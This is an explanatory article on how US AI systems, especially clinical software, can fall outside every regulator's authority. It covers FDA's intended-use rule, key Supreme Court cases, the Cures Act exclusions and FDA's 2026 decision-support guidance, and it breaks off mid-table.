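# Jurisdictional Gaps in AI Regulation: How Consequential Systems Fall Outside Every Regulator's Authority

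## How can an important AI system have no regulator?

A jurisdictional gap in AI regulation exists when no government agency has legal authority over the safety or performance of an AI system. The United States has no general AI regulator. Congress has split the oversight of products and services among agencies by field. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers medicines and medical devices, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers hazards at work, the Consumer Product Safety Commission covers household goods, and other agencies cover finance, transport and communications. An AI system has a regulator if it fits one of these fields. Whether it fits depends on the wording of a statute, which often has little to do with how much harm the system could cause. As a result, some systems fit none of the fields, including some that influence which treatment a patient gets.

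People also call a system "unregulated" when an agency could act but has decided not to. From the outside, this looks the same as a case where no agency has authority, but the causes and remedies are different.

### Where an agency's authority comes from

American agencies have only the powers Congress gave them, and none has a general power to protect the public. "Administrative agencies are creatures of statute," the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022). *The Delegation Doctrine*, by the law professor Jonathan Adler, describes federal agencies as starting with no regulatory power over domestic affairs. An official who learns of a dangerous product must therefore first determine whether the product, the firm or the conduct fits the wording of a statute that the agency administers.

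An agency's authority depends on the wording of its statute, and Congress has defined that authority in several ways. The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates a type of product. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) apply to a type of firm, the clinical laboratory, which the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services certifies and inspects. OSHA's statute applies to an activity, employment. The definition of a medical device, in section 201(h) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, depends largely on intended use. A machine or similar article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. One product can therefore be a medical device while another with the same sensor is not.

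The OSHA case shows that a jurisdictional trigger can block even a rule with large expected benefits. In November 2021 the agency ordered employers with at least 100 workers to require COVID-19 vaccination or weekly testing. The rule covered about 84 million people, and the government expected it to save more than 6,500 lives. The Court declined to weigh those lives against the costs and blocked the rule because Congress had empowered OSHA to regulate occupational hazards, and people catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sporting events as well as at work. The Court did not doubt that OSHA could regulate researchers who handle the virus, because their job creates the danger.

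FDA's rules for devices give an idea of what hangs on meeting a trigger. FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from Class I (lowest) to Class III (highest), as FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains. Makers in every class must follow what the law calls general controls, such as registering with the agency, reporting injuries and malfunctions, and running a quality system. For moderate and high risks there is also premarket review, an examination before the product may go on sale, and FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three routes through it:

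- Premarket notification, or 510(k), is for a device of low to moderate risk that resembles one already legally on the market. The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the old one.
- A De Novo request is for a device of low to moderate risk with no such predecessor. It exists because a new type of device starts in Class III automatically, however harmless it may be, and the maker needs a way to move it down.
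- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, without leaning on a comparison.

FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices for marketing, most of them through the 510(k) process (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026)). A 510(k) submission now averages more than 1,000 pages. If a product doesn't meet the definition of a device, its maker doesn't have to submit a 510(k) to FDA before sale or report injuries afterwards. Class I devices usually skip premarket review too, but their makers must still follow FDA's general controls, and FDA can act if something goes wrong. A product can therefore reach the market without review and still be within FDA's jurisdiction.

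### Five ways out

An AI system can escape sector regulation in any of these ways:

- It never met the definition. An activity monitor that measures the body, but that nobody intends or markets for a medical purpose, is not a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms.
- Congress excluded it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took software for the administrative support of a health care facility out of the device definition.
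- The agency declines to enforce. In FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency announced that it "does not intend to examine" low-risk wellness products for compliance with device law.
- A court removed it. In March 2025 a federal judge in Texas threw out FDA's rule treating laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and performs itself, as devices.
- The law binds a different party from the one that built the system. If OSHA set a standard for the pace of work in warehouses, it would bind the warehouse as employer, and the company that wrote the scheduling algorithm would owe OSHA nothing.

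An agency has no power over a product if the product doesn't meet the definition in the agency's statute, Congress has excluded it, or a court has ruled that the agency lacks authority. Each of these is a true gap unless another agency's statute covers the product. For example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission generally has no authority over medical devices, but it may have authority over a wellness gadget that doesn't count as one.

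An agency that announces it will not enforce a rule, a practice called enforcement discretion, keeps its authority, so this is not a gap in this sense. In January 2026, FDA announced that it would not enforce its device requirements for some clinical decision support software, which gives doctors information or recommendations about a patient's care. The policy covers software that offers a single recommendation, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other statutory criteria. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that FDA kept its reading of the statute. The agency still regards such software as a device and could resume enforcement by publishing new guidance. It replaced its January 6 guidance with another version on January 29, so such a change can come quickly.

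FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with device rules. This policy makes it hard to tell which products fall outside the law and which ones FDA has chosen to leave alone. A person wearing the product would notice no difference, but anyone who wants it reviewed needs to know which case applies, because that determines whom to ask.

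If the agency has authority but is not using it, the people to persuade are its leaders, or the President and members of Congress who can put pressure on them. Courts seldom help. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about FDA, the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges presumptively cannot review an agency's decision not to bring enforcement proceedings, and that nothing in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act overcomes that presumption. If the agency lacks authority, lobbying it is wasted effort, since guidance cannot create a power that Congress withheld. Congress has to amend the statute, or a higher court has to reverse the ruling that took the power away. The Cures Act is an unusual intermediate case because it lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring an excluded software function back under device law, after notice and public comment, on finding that it would be reasonably likely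 to have serious adverse health consequences.

Sometimes a regulator has authority over the company that uses a system but not over its developer. In the warehouse example, OSHA can regulate how the employer uses the algorithm, and employers who face fines may demand better software from their suppliers. But OSHA cannot order the developer to test the algorithm, disclose how it works or fix it for every customer at once. Whether this is a gap depends on whether the hazard comes from how a particular employer uses the system or from the system's design. If the design is at fault, the remedy is to impose a duty on the developer, which again requires legislation.

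### How courts review a claim of authority

An agency that finds a product just outside its field can also read its statute broadly and claim authority over the product anyway. For forty years, courts made this fairly easy under a doctrine named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). Judges first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, they followed Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept the agency's interpretation as long as it was reasonable, even if they would have read the statute differently.

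In June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A fisheries agency had required some Atlantic herring boats to pay up to $710 a day for the government observers they carried, although the statute named three groups that must pay for observers and these boats were not among them. The lower courts sided with the agency because they found the text unclear enough or the agency's reading reasonable enough. In the opinion, which FindLaw (2024) reproduces, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. In his view, even an ambiguous statute has a single best meaning, which the court must find. He added that deference to an agency is perhaps "least appropriate" when the ambiguity concerns the scope of the agency's own power, as it does in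 a jurisdictional gap.

Agencies kept a good deal of their influence in court after *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it. Where Congress has expressly left a matter to an agency's discretion, courts must respect that and decide only whether the agency stayed within its limits. Earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* also stand. The Congressional Research Service, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), expected the change to matter most in the lower courts, because the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016.

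In practice, this affects AI regulation that relies on old definitions. Congress created FDA's device framework in 1976, without machine learning in mind. Under *Chevron*, that silence favored the agency, because courts would defer to its reading if it was reasonable. Now the agency has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one. It may well succeed, since the best meaning of broad words can itself be broad.

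The major questions doctrine can make it even harder for an agency to establish its authority. When an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, especially one it has newly found in an old statute, the Supreme Court has required "clear congressional authorization", which in practice means stronger support in the text than an ordinary rule would need. The Court has used the doctrine against climate regulation and student loan cancellation, and it reasoned similarly about OSHA's vaccine rule.

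It is unclear how much force the major questions doctrine still has. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in February 2026, the Court struck down tariffs that the President had imposed under an emergency powers statute. Only three of the six Justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, so that part of the opinion is not binding, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), law professor Ronald Levin concludes that the doctrine may matter less than it had seemed to, partly because Justice Amy Coney Barrett now describes it as ordinary interpretation. He may be right, but the dissent gives some reason for caution. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing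 for the three dissenters, argued that the statute authorized tariffs clearly enough to satisfy the doctrine, and did not reject the doctrine itself.

None of these cases concerned AI, so applying them to it is a guess. A judge would probably not treat FDA's claim to one more kind of diagnostic software as a major question. A judge would be much more likely to see one if an agency used a decades-old product statute to claim authority over all general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and have no single stated use.

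### What remains when no sector regulator applies

A system without a sector regulator is still subject to laws that apply to businesses in general. Consumer protection agencies, chiefly the Federal Trade Commission at the federal level, can pursue a company that deceives its customers about what a product does. People injured by a product can also sue. Dowd notes in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*, a summary of that ruling, that an agency's decision not to act leaves civil claims open to anyone with legal standing.

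These remedies mostly arrive after the harm. In premarket review, the maker must produce evidence before anyone relies on the product, and the reviewer looks at performance across many patients. A lawsuit depends on one injured person noticing the injury, connecting it to the software and proving the connection, often against a company that holds all the technical records. This is especially hard with diagnostic software. Suppose one program misses one tumor in ten and a better program misses one in twenty. The weaker program harms many people, but no patient can tell from their own case whether the better one would have caught the tumor, and some will never learn that software was involved.

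Premarket review costs money and delays useful products. The FDA also assesses a device at one point in time, expecting it to stay largely unchanged, and the Congressional Research Service observes that AI-enabled devices do not fit that expectation well. The threat of a lawsuit, meanwhile, can make a developer careful in advance, and it extends to products that no legislator foresaw.

States can impose either kind of control. New York already reviews certain laboratory tests before laboratories may offer them, a program that the law firm Ropes & Gray compares to FDA's premarket review. The Texas ruling against FDA did not affect New York's program. Other states could adopt similar programs, but Ropes & Gray doubts that many will, because few have the money or expertise.

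## How does a maker's intended use decide what FDA can regulate?

The device definition in section 201(h) (21 U.S.C. 321(h)) depends largely on intended use, so FDA needs a way to establish what a maker intends. Its rule for doing so is 21 CFR 801.4. The hardest disputes are over how much FDA may infer from other evidence when a maker claims no medical purpose for its product.

### The definition, clause by clause

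Under *Definitions; generally*, in the U.S. Code, a product must pass four tests to be a device:

- It is the right kind of thing. The statute lists instruments, machines, implants, "in vitro" reagents (substances for testing samples outside the body) and several other items, then adds any "similar or related article". Components, parts and accessories count too.
- It has a medical connection, which can take any of three forms. An official reference work, such as the United States Pharmacopeia, recognizes it. Or someone intends it for diagnosing "disease or other conditions", or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Or someone intends it to affect the structure or any function of the body.
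- It does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body, or by being metabolized. This separates devices from drugs.
- It is not a software function that Congress has excluded.

The second test decides most cases. Two of its three forms depend on intent, and both are broad. A diagnostic product can qualify even if it doesn't involve a disease, because the test includes the words "or other conditions". A product that affects the body can qualify even if all its users are healthy.

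None of the four tests concerns danger or accuracy. FDA considers risk only afterwards, when it classifies the device. A tongue depressor is therefore a device, but a program that influences which patients a hospital sees first may not be if its maker sells it for scheduling.

The fourth test applies to each function of a program separately. The Congressional Research Service says FDA has authority over only the software functions that meet the definition, so one program can contain functions that FDA can regulate and others that it can't.

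### How FDA establishes what a maker intends

FDA's regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labeling. In two criminal trials over mislabeled drugs, judges told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information. That information includes the maker's own account of its intentions, but the account isn't conclusive.

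The rule names three sources of evidence: what the responsible people express, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution. FDA's 2020 proposal to amend the rule gives examples of each. A maker can express a medical purpose indirectly, through a product name such as "e-Cialis". A device's design can contradict its label, as when it includes diagnostic software but its stated use does not include diagnosis. For circumstances of distribution, FDA cited people selling balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert. FDA sometimes needs only one piece of evidence and sometimes several.

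The evidence FDA uses to determine a product's intended use depends on whether the maker has submitted the product for review. During premarket review, according to FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017), FDA typically takes the intended use from the maker's submission, especially the draft labeling. Once the product is on the market, FDA can use a much wider range of evidence. If the maker never submitted the product, FDA has to establish its intended use from advertising, sales practices and the product itself.

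### What FDA changed in 2021

FDA first wrote the rule in 1952 and amended it in 2021 because of a dispute about the rule's last sentence, which required a manufacturer to provide labeling for any other use it knew people would make of its product. Drug companies pointed out that if a company learned doctors were prescribing an approved drug for another use, it would have to add directions for that use, and under the statute a drug with new directions would need a new approval. On that reading, a company could break the law just by learning how doctors were prescribing its drug.

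FDA proposed deleting the sentence in 2015. In January 2017 it rewrote the sentence instead, with a duty that depended on "the totality of the evidence". Industry groups objected that this was a new legal standard, and FDA postponed the change and eventually withdrew it. The final version, published in the Federal Register (2021), deleted the old sentence, limited the use of knowledge as evidence, and added the words "design or composition". It took effect on September 1, 2021.

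FDA maintains that the amendment describes its existing practice and brings no new products under its authority. Some commenters still wanted the reference to design removed because they feared it would discourage companies from building products with several possible uses. FDA disagreed and gave the example of a program containing a medical function that the maker has locked. FDA may not review that function if it isn't part of the submission, but the maker must obtain any required authorization before unlocking it.

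### What a maker's knowledge of actual use can prove

Under the amended rule, FDA does not treat a firm as intending a new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its device that way. This applies only to devices that FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorized, or that are exempt from premarket notification. FDA confirmed in a Federal Register footnote that its position does not cover products "not already legally marketed as medical products for at least one use".

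The limit on knowledge therefore doesn't protect a program that its maker sells for ordinary purposes and has never submitted to FDA. In 2020 FDA went further and listed the "known use" of such products as relevant evidence of intent, giving as examples an industrial chemical that people take to lose weight and herbal products that people take for pain. The limit also mentions only health care providers, so even the maker of an authorized device can't rely on it directly when patients find a new use themselves.

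Knowing that customers use a product for medical purposes does not automatically make it a device. The company behind a popular spreadsheet program surely knows that some doctors calculate doses with it, but hardly anyone would call the spreadsheet a medical device. The statute requires intent, and the rule says only that knowledge of use "may" show it. In most of the cases FDA cites, the government had other evidence, such as a drug ingredient or a suggestive way of selling the product. Whether knowledge alone could be enough for software that nobody has submitted to FDA remains open, and since *Loper Bright* a court would decide that question without deferring to the agency.

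### Off-label use and the practice of medicine

Doctors often use an authorized product for a purpose, or on a kind of patient, that its labeling does not include. This off-label use is generally legal. FDA has long left such decisions to the doctor's judgment, and Congress wrote that policy into law for devices in 21 U.S.C. 396. A hospital doctor can therefore use software on children's scans even if FDA cleared it only for adults, and FDA cannot forbid this.

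The maker has less freedom than the doctor. FDA describes a drug company that notices children's clinics ordering a product approved only for adults. If the company does nothing to encourage the orders, knowing about them does not establish a new intended use. But if a company repeatedly sends salespeople and large amounts of free samples to a doctor whose patients fall outside the approved group, FDA may count that as evidence of a new intended use.

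The Constitution also sets a limit. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the government could not prosecute a drug company or its representatives merely for truthful speech promoting the lawful off-label use of an approved drug. The same court later explained that prosecutors could still use promotional speech as evidence of a company's intent.

Leaving off-label use to doctors has benefits, since FDA's labels can lag behind medical knowledge and some patients have no authorized treatment, but it also means that people receive products in ways FDA never reviewed. FDA's proposal cites a study of about 46,000 patients in which Eguale and colleagues found more adverse events with off-label use of prescription drugs, particularly where strong scientific evidence was lacking. The study can't give a rate for software, but software has a similar problem because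 a program can perform well on the patients its maker tested and badly on others.

Section 396 protects a doctor's choice to use a legally marketed device. FDA can still act against a company that sells an unauthorized device, even if the users are doctors.

### One program with three sets of claims

Suppose a company writes a program that reads heart-rate data from a wristband and produces a daily score for how hard the wearer's heart is working. It sells the same code to three groups of customers.

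| What the company claims | Likely legal result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The score helps a hospital forecast how many nurses it will need | Not a device | Congress excluded software for the administrative support of a health care facility |
| The score helps people plan exercise and rest | Not a device while the claims stay unrelated to disease | Congress excluded software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle |
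| The score warns of early heart failure | A device, probably needing FDA review before sale | The company intends it for diagnosing disease |

The program makes the same errors in all three cases. If it underestimates the strain on a failing heart, a customer using it for diagnosis may miss the illness, a hospital may put too few nurses on a ward, and a runner may train when they should see a doctor. The chance of harm differs in each case, so it makes some sense to treat them differently. But FDA would have authority only over the version sold for heart failure, even if the hospital's staffing decisions hurt more people.

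The table applies only if the company's conduct matches its claims. If its salespeople showed cardiologists how to spot heart failure with the "staffing" version, FDA could use that as evidence of a diagnostic purpose. Intended use can also change after the first sale. Under section 801.4, a distributor who bought the exercise version and resold it to clinics for diagnosis would have to supply labeling for the new use, whatever the original company intended.

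### A broad reading that won: *Bacto-Unidisk*

The Supreme Court has considered how broadly to read these definitions in two cases, with opposite results. *United States v. An Article of Drug, Bacto-Unidisk* (1969) concerned small paper discs soaked in antibiotics. A laboratory placed a disc on a sample grown from a patient's infection. If the sample stopped growing around a particular antibiotic, the doctor knew that the antibiotic might work. The discs never touched a patient and were used only to provide information.

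FDA began requiring advance testing of the discs in 1960, after doctors and hospitals complained and a survey showed that the discs' stated potency was unreliable. In 1962 the government seized a shipment that had not gone through this testing. At that time only drugs had to be tested before sale. If the discs were devices, the government could punish false labels and contamination but could not require the testing. If they were neither drugs nor devices, the Act did not apply at all.

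The manufacturer won in the lower courts. The trial judge conceded that the discs literally fit the definition of a drug, because they were articles for use in treating disease, but thought it "ridiculous" to call them drugs when no doctor would. The appeals court added that Congress had not meant to cover things that help with treatment only indirectly, by informing the doctor's choice.

The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the statutory meaning of "drug" was far wider than the medical one, and that Congress had intended the Act to be "as broad as its literal language indicates". It also reasoned that judges should read a public health statute generously, in keeping with its purpose.

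Congress has since given FDA the power to review devices before sale, so the agency no longer needs to call such a product a drug. The case still helps FDA regulate diagnostic software, which also affects patients only through the information it provides. The appeals court's distinction between direct and indirect use would have excluded most of this software. Judges today may be less willing to rely on a statute's general purpose, but the Court's argument from the text doesn't depend on that purpose.

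### A broad reading that lost: *Brown & Williamson*

In 1996 FDA claimed authority over cigarettes, after telling Congress for decades that it had none unless the seller made medical claims. It argued that nicotine affects the body and that tobacco companies intend it to. FDA pointed out that the effects were widely known, that people smoked mainly to get them, and that the companies had designed cigarettes to deliver active doses of nicotine. On this theory, a company could intend a drug effect without advertising it.

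The companies replied that "intended" refers only to what a seller claims. The Supreme Court did not settle that question in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The majority assumed for the sake of argument that a product could have an intended effect without such a claim, and ruled against FDA for other reasons (opinion on FindLaw).

The Court relied mainly on the structure of the Act, which requires FDA to ensure that every drug and device on the market is safe and effective for its intended use. FDA had found that tobacco was unsafe and was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. The Court reasoned that if cigarettes were devices, FDA would have to ban them. But Congress had decided against a ban, since it had passed six statutes on tobacco and health since 1965, all on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. Congress had also rejected bills to give FDA authority over tobacco.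 The majority concluded that tobacco did not fit in the Act.

FDA had tried to avoid this by arguing that a ban would itself be dangerous, because millions of addicted people would suffer withdrawal or turn to a black market. The Court answered that the Act requires FDA to determine whether a product is safe for the person using it, and that the effects of banning it are a separate question. FDA lost 5–4 even though the Court applied *Chevron*, because the majority thought Congress had already settled the issue.

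The decision left tobacco, the country's leading cause of preventable death, outside FDA's authority for nine years. Congress gave FDA that authority by statute in 2009, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*.

FDA would not face the same obstacle with most medical software, because it would not have to choose between a ban and no regulation. It can review a diagnostic program, demand improvements and allow it on the market. The Court's reliance on history is a greater threat to FDA. If the agency has spent years telling Congress that it lacks authority over something, and Congress has legislated on that understanding, courts will be skeptical if the agency later claims that authority.

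The Supreme Court also left the meaning of "intended" unsettled in *Brown & Williamson*. The four dissenting Justices sided with FDA on that point, noting that the Act says "intended", not "claimed". Lower courts have repeatedly accepted evidence of intent from "any relevant source", and FDA believes that very few, if any, have excluded evidence merely because it wasn't promotional. These decisions give FDA's position good support, but the Supreme Court could still reject it.

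### Is intent a sensible test?

The best argument for an intent test is that it keeps FDA away from ordinary goods, many of which can affect the body or help someone treat an illness. The Federal Register gives the example of silicone. FDA has no authority over silicone for industrial purposes, but the government prosecuted a clinic operator who injected it into people to enlarge their buttocks or breasts. A test based only on what silicone can do would cover both uses. Other laws also depend on intent. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, doesn't regulate a car unless someone intends it to fly.

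An intended-use test also lets makers know in advance, at least in principle, whether FDA can regulate their product. A company knows what it is claiming and can decide whether a medical claim is worth the cost of FDA review. Courts have rejected arguments that the Act is too vague for people to follow. But makers have less notice as FDA relies on more kinds of evidence, because a company can control its advertisements much more easily than it can predict what FDA will infer from its product's design, its customers and its emails.

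The main objection to relying only on a maker's claims is that a company could avoid regulation through its choice of words. It could sell a diagnostic product, leave the word "diagnosis" off the box and let customers work out what the product is for. FDA makes this argument when it defends the use of other evidence. Some commenters suggested that FDA could rely on other legal powers, or ask Congress to deal with particular products. FDA replied that remedies after a sale do not prevent the first injuries.

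In *United States v. Johnson* (2006), the defendant sold an ingredient of cough medicine for recreational use, and five customers died in the four months he was in business. Prosecutors could not use the narcotics laws because the substance was not on the government's list of controlled drugs. They relied instead on the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applied because his intended use made the ingredient a drug. He received a sentence of more than six years.

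### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

A disclaimer does not protect a seller whose conduct contradicts it. In *United States v. Carlson* (2016), the owner and staff of a shop sold synthetic marijuana as incense and bath salts labeled "not for human consumption". They knew customers were buying it to get high, and the jury convicted them. Another seller offered steroids and the active ingredients of erectile dysfunction drugs "for research only", and a jury convicted him on all 23 counts.

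The same reasoning applies to devices. In a 1992 case over surgeons' gloves, the manufacturer argued that it had not intended them for medical procedures. The court disagreed, partly because the only customer was the US government, which bought them solely for medical use. FDA has also considered products labeled "laser pointers" to be devices when other evidence showed that the seller meant them to treat cancer or diabetes.

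A truthful disclaimer can still matter a great deal. It is evidence of intent like any other statement, and FDA has little evidence to rebut it if the product's design, marketing and customers are all consistent with it. Claims can be especially important when the product has no physical effect of its own. In one 1963 case, honey was treated as a drug because the seller promoted it as a cure for various diseases. Without those claims, it would have been food.

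Disclaimers may be more useful to software companies than they were to the defendants in these cases. A prescription drug hidden in a packet of "herbal tea" is chemical evidence of what the tea is for. But a program that calculates a heart score may be equally useful for exercise, staffing and diagnosis, and its code may not show which use the maker intended. FDA can cite a diagnostic function in the design as evidence of intended use, but that is convincing only if the function has no other plausible use. Otherwise, FDA has to rely more on how the company sells the program, and a careful company can keep its sales material consistent with its disclaimer.

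## Which clinical software have Congress and FDA released from device rules?

Some software is exempt from FDA's device rules even though its maker openly sells it for medical use. In 2016 Congress removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a device, including some programs that advise doctors on diagnosis and treatment. FDA regards some other medical software as devices but has said it will not enforce the rules against it, and in January 2026 it extended that policy to more products.

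### FDA's policy before 2016

Before Congress acted, FDA was already choosing not to enforce device rules against much low-risk software. Its early digital health guidance named specific areas for this enforcement discretion, according to Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023). FDA published a draft policy of this kind for wellness products in January 2015 and finalized it in July 2016.

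These policies gave companies little security, because FDA could withdraw them. Citeline's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs*, a trade report from shortly before the final votes, describes more than three years of efforts in Congress to settle the matter by statute. Lobbyists for the makers of decision support software were "delighted" that lawmakers were bypassing FDA.

### What Congress excluded

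The 21st Century Cures Act became law on December 13, 2016. Its section 3060, which Shapiro and Newberger (2017), in *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation*, explained soon after enactment, added section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section excludes software functions for:

- administrative support of a health care facility, such as billing, appointment schedules and business analytics
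- maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if the function is unrelated to disease
- electronic patient records
- transferring, storing, converting or displaying certain data and results
- clinical decision support that meets four criteria

Most of these exclusions matched what FDA was already doing, as Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* noted at the time, though some may have gone further. The larger change was legal, because FDA can no longer reclaim these functions by rewriting its guidance. They stay outside device law unless the Secretary of Health and Human Services uses the special procedure for functions likely to have serious health consequences. In April 2021 FDA removed them from eight of its device classification regulations, including the one for medical image storage, according to Emergo by UL (2021).

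### The four criteria for decision support

Congress excluded decision support software only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from tests on samples outside the body, or signals and patterns from equipment that takes measurements of the body, such as a heart monitor.
2. Its maker intends it to display, analyze or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
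3. Its maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. Its maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The exemption excludes software that analyzes medical images or signals, which keeps a large share of medical AI under FDA's authority. Most of the AI-enabled devices FDA has authorized are in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service, and software in those fields often analyzes scans or electrical traces. A picture taken for a non-medical purpose also counts as a medical image if software analyzes it for a medical purpose.

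It is harder to say when a series of measurements becomes a "pattern". FDA treats one blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Routine vital signs from separate appointments generally don't form a pattern, while five successive intervals between heartbeats do. Developers have to guess how FDA would treat cases between these examples. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that FDA has deleted a statement about the importance of sampling frequency, which may mean it will now tolerate more measurements. But FDA still cites sampling frequency to explain why the five heartbeat intervals are a pattern.

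FDA has loosened the requirement that the software use "medical information." In 2022 it limited the term to information that professionals normally discuss with each other or with patients. It now also accepts less commonly discussed information if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to the patient's care. That condition is FDA's interpretation and does not appear in the statutory criterion, so a company could ask a court to reject it.

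A program can list and rank possible treatments for a patient's glaucoma without FDA considering it a device. FDA does consider it a device if it gives a specific diagnosis or tells the doctor which treatment to use. An early critique, FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software*, asked how the agency would tell a recommendation from a directive.

So that doctors can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, FDA recommends that the maker identify the software's users, patients and input data, describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, and show the doctor relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data. In one FDA example, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and summarizes its performance,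 but does not adequately disclose the input data, the independence of the development and validation data, or the variables that most influenced a recommendation. FDA considers the program a device solely because of this inadequate disclosure.

This criterion depends on whether a doctor could check a recommendation, but a doctor who could check it may still not. FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. This bias can lead doctors to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

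None of the four criteria sets an accuracy standard. FDA recommends that makers tell doctors about their validation results, but if the software meets the criteria, the agency has no authority under device law to verify those results.

### Software for patients

The decision support exclusion applies only to software for health professionals. If a program gives the same kind of recommendation to patients or caregivers, FDA considers it a device. One of its examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for a diabetic patient from meals, blood glucose and planned exercise.

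This makes some sense because the exclusion relies on a trained person to catch the software's mistakes, and most patients can't do that. Patient software may still avoid FDA's rules through the healthy lifestyle exclusion if it has nothing to do with disease, and FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules against some low-risk programs that don't qualify.

### What FDA changed between 2022 and 2026

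FDA published drafts of its decision support guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. The final version significantly narrowed FDA's reading of the exclusion, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022). Covington reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that some of FDA's conditions had no basis in the statute. Former FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb worried that developers would limit what their generative AI products could do to avoid device regulation. For example, a program that had found the one right treatment was less likely to be regulated as a device if it presented several.

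The January 2026 guidance answers some of these complaints:

| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | A device | Still a device, but FDA will not enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a specific disease | A device | FDA deleted this statement and now lists several risk scores as examples of enforcement discretion |
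| Time-critical decisions | A device, because the software does not merely support or provide recommendations | A device, because the doctor lacks time to review the basis for the recommendation |
| Disclosure of the software's logic | A plain-language account of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which may include the logic or methods |

FDA's policy on single recommendations applies when only one option is clinically appropriate, but FDA has not explained how to decide this, as Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) observes. In one example, FDA would allow a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". In another, it would allow software to recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although several antibiotics work for many infections. The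 developer must make this judgment first, and FDA may never check it.

The change on time-critical software makes little practical difference. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency no longer counts against software under the criterion on recommendations but still counts under the one on independent review. Software must meet all four criteria to be released from device rules, so failing either one makes it a device. A program that analyzes hospital records to detect sepsis or stroke and alert a doctor is therefore still a device that FDA intends to regulate.

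Developers gained more from the change on disclosure. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the 2022 recommendations were "virtually impossible to meet", partly because companies wanted to protect proprietary technology. FDA still asks for descriptions of the data and the validation results, but it now accepts less detail about the algorithm and warns against overloading doctors with information. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) nevertheless advises makers of opaque systems, such as black-box language models, to expect device regulation. That advice seems right, because a summary of how a model generally works may not show a doctor why it made a particular recommendation.

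### One heart-risk score in three versions

FDA's own example of a cardiovascular risk score shows how the criteria and the enforcement policy work together. The basic version predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for brain natriuretic peptide. FDA then changes one feature at a time:

| Version | Where it fails the criteria | Result |
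|---|---|---|
| Basic score | It gives a specific output instead of options | A device, but FDA does not intend to enforce its rules |
| Same score, with genetic variants of no established relevance as an added input | It uses data that FDA does not accept as medical information and treats as a pattern or signal | A device that FDA intends to regulate |
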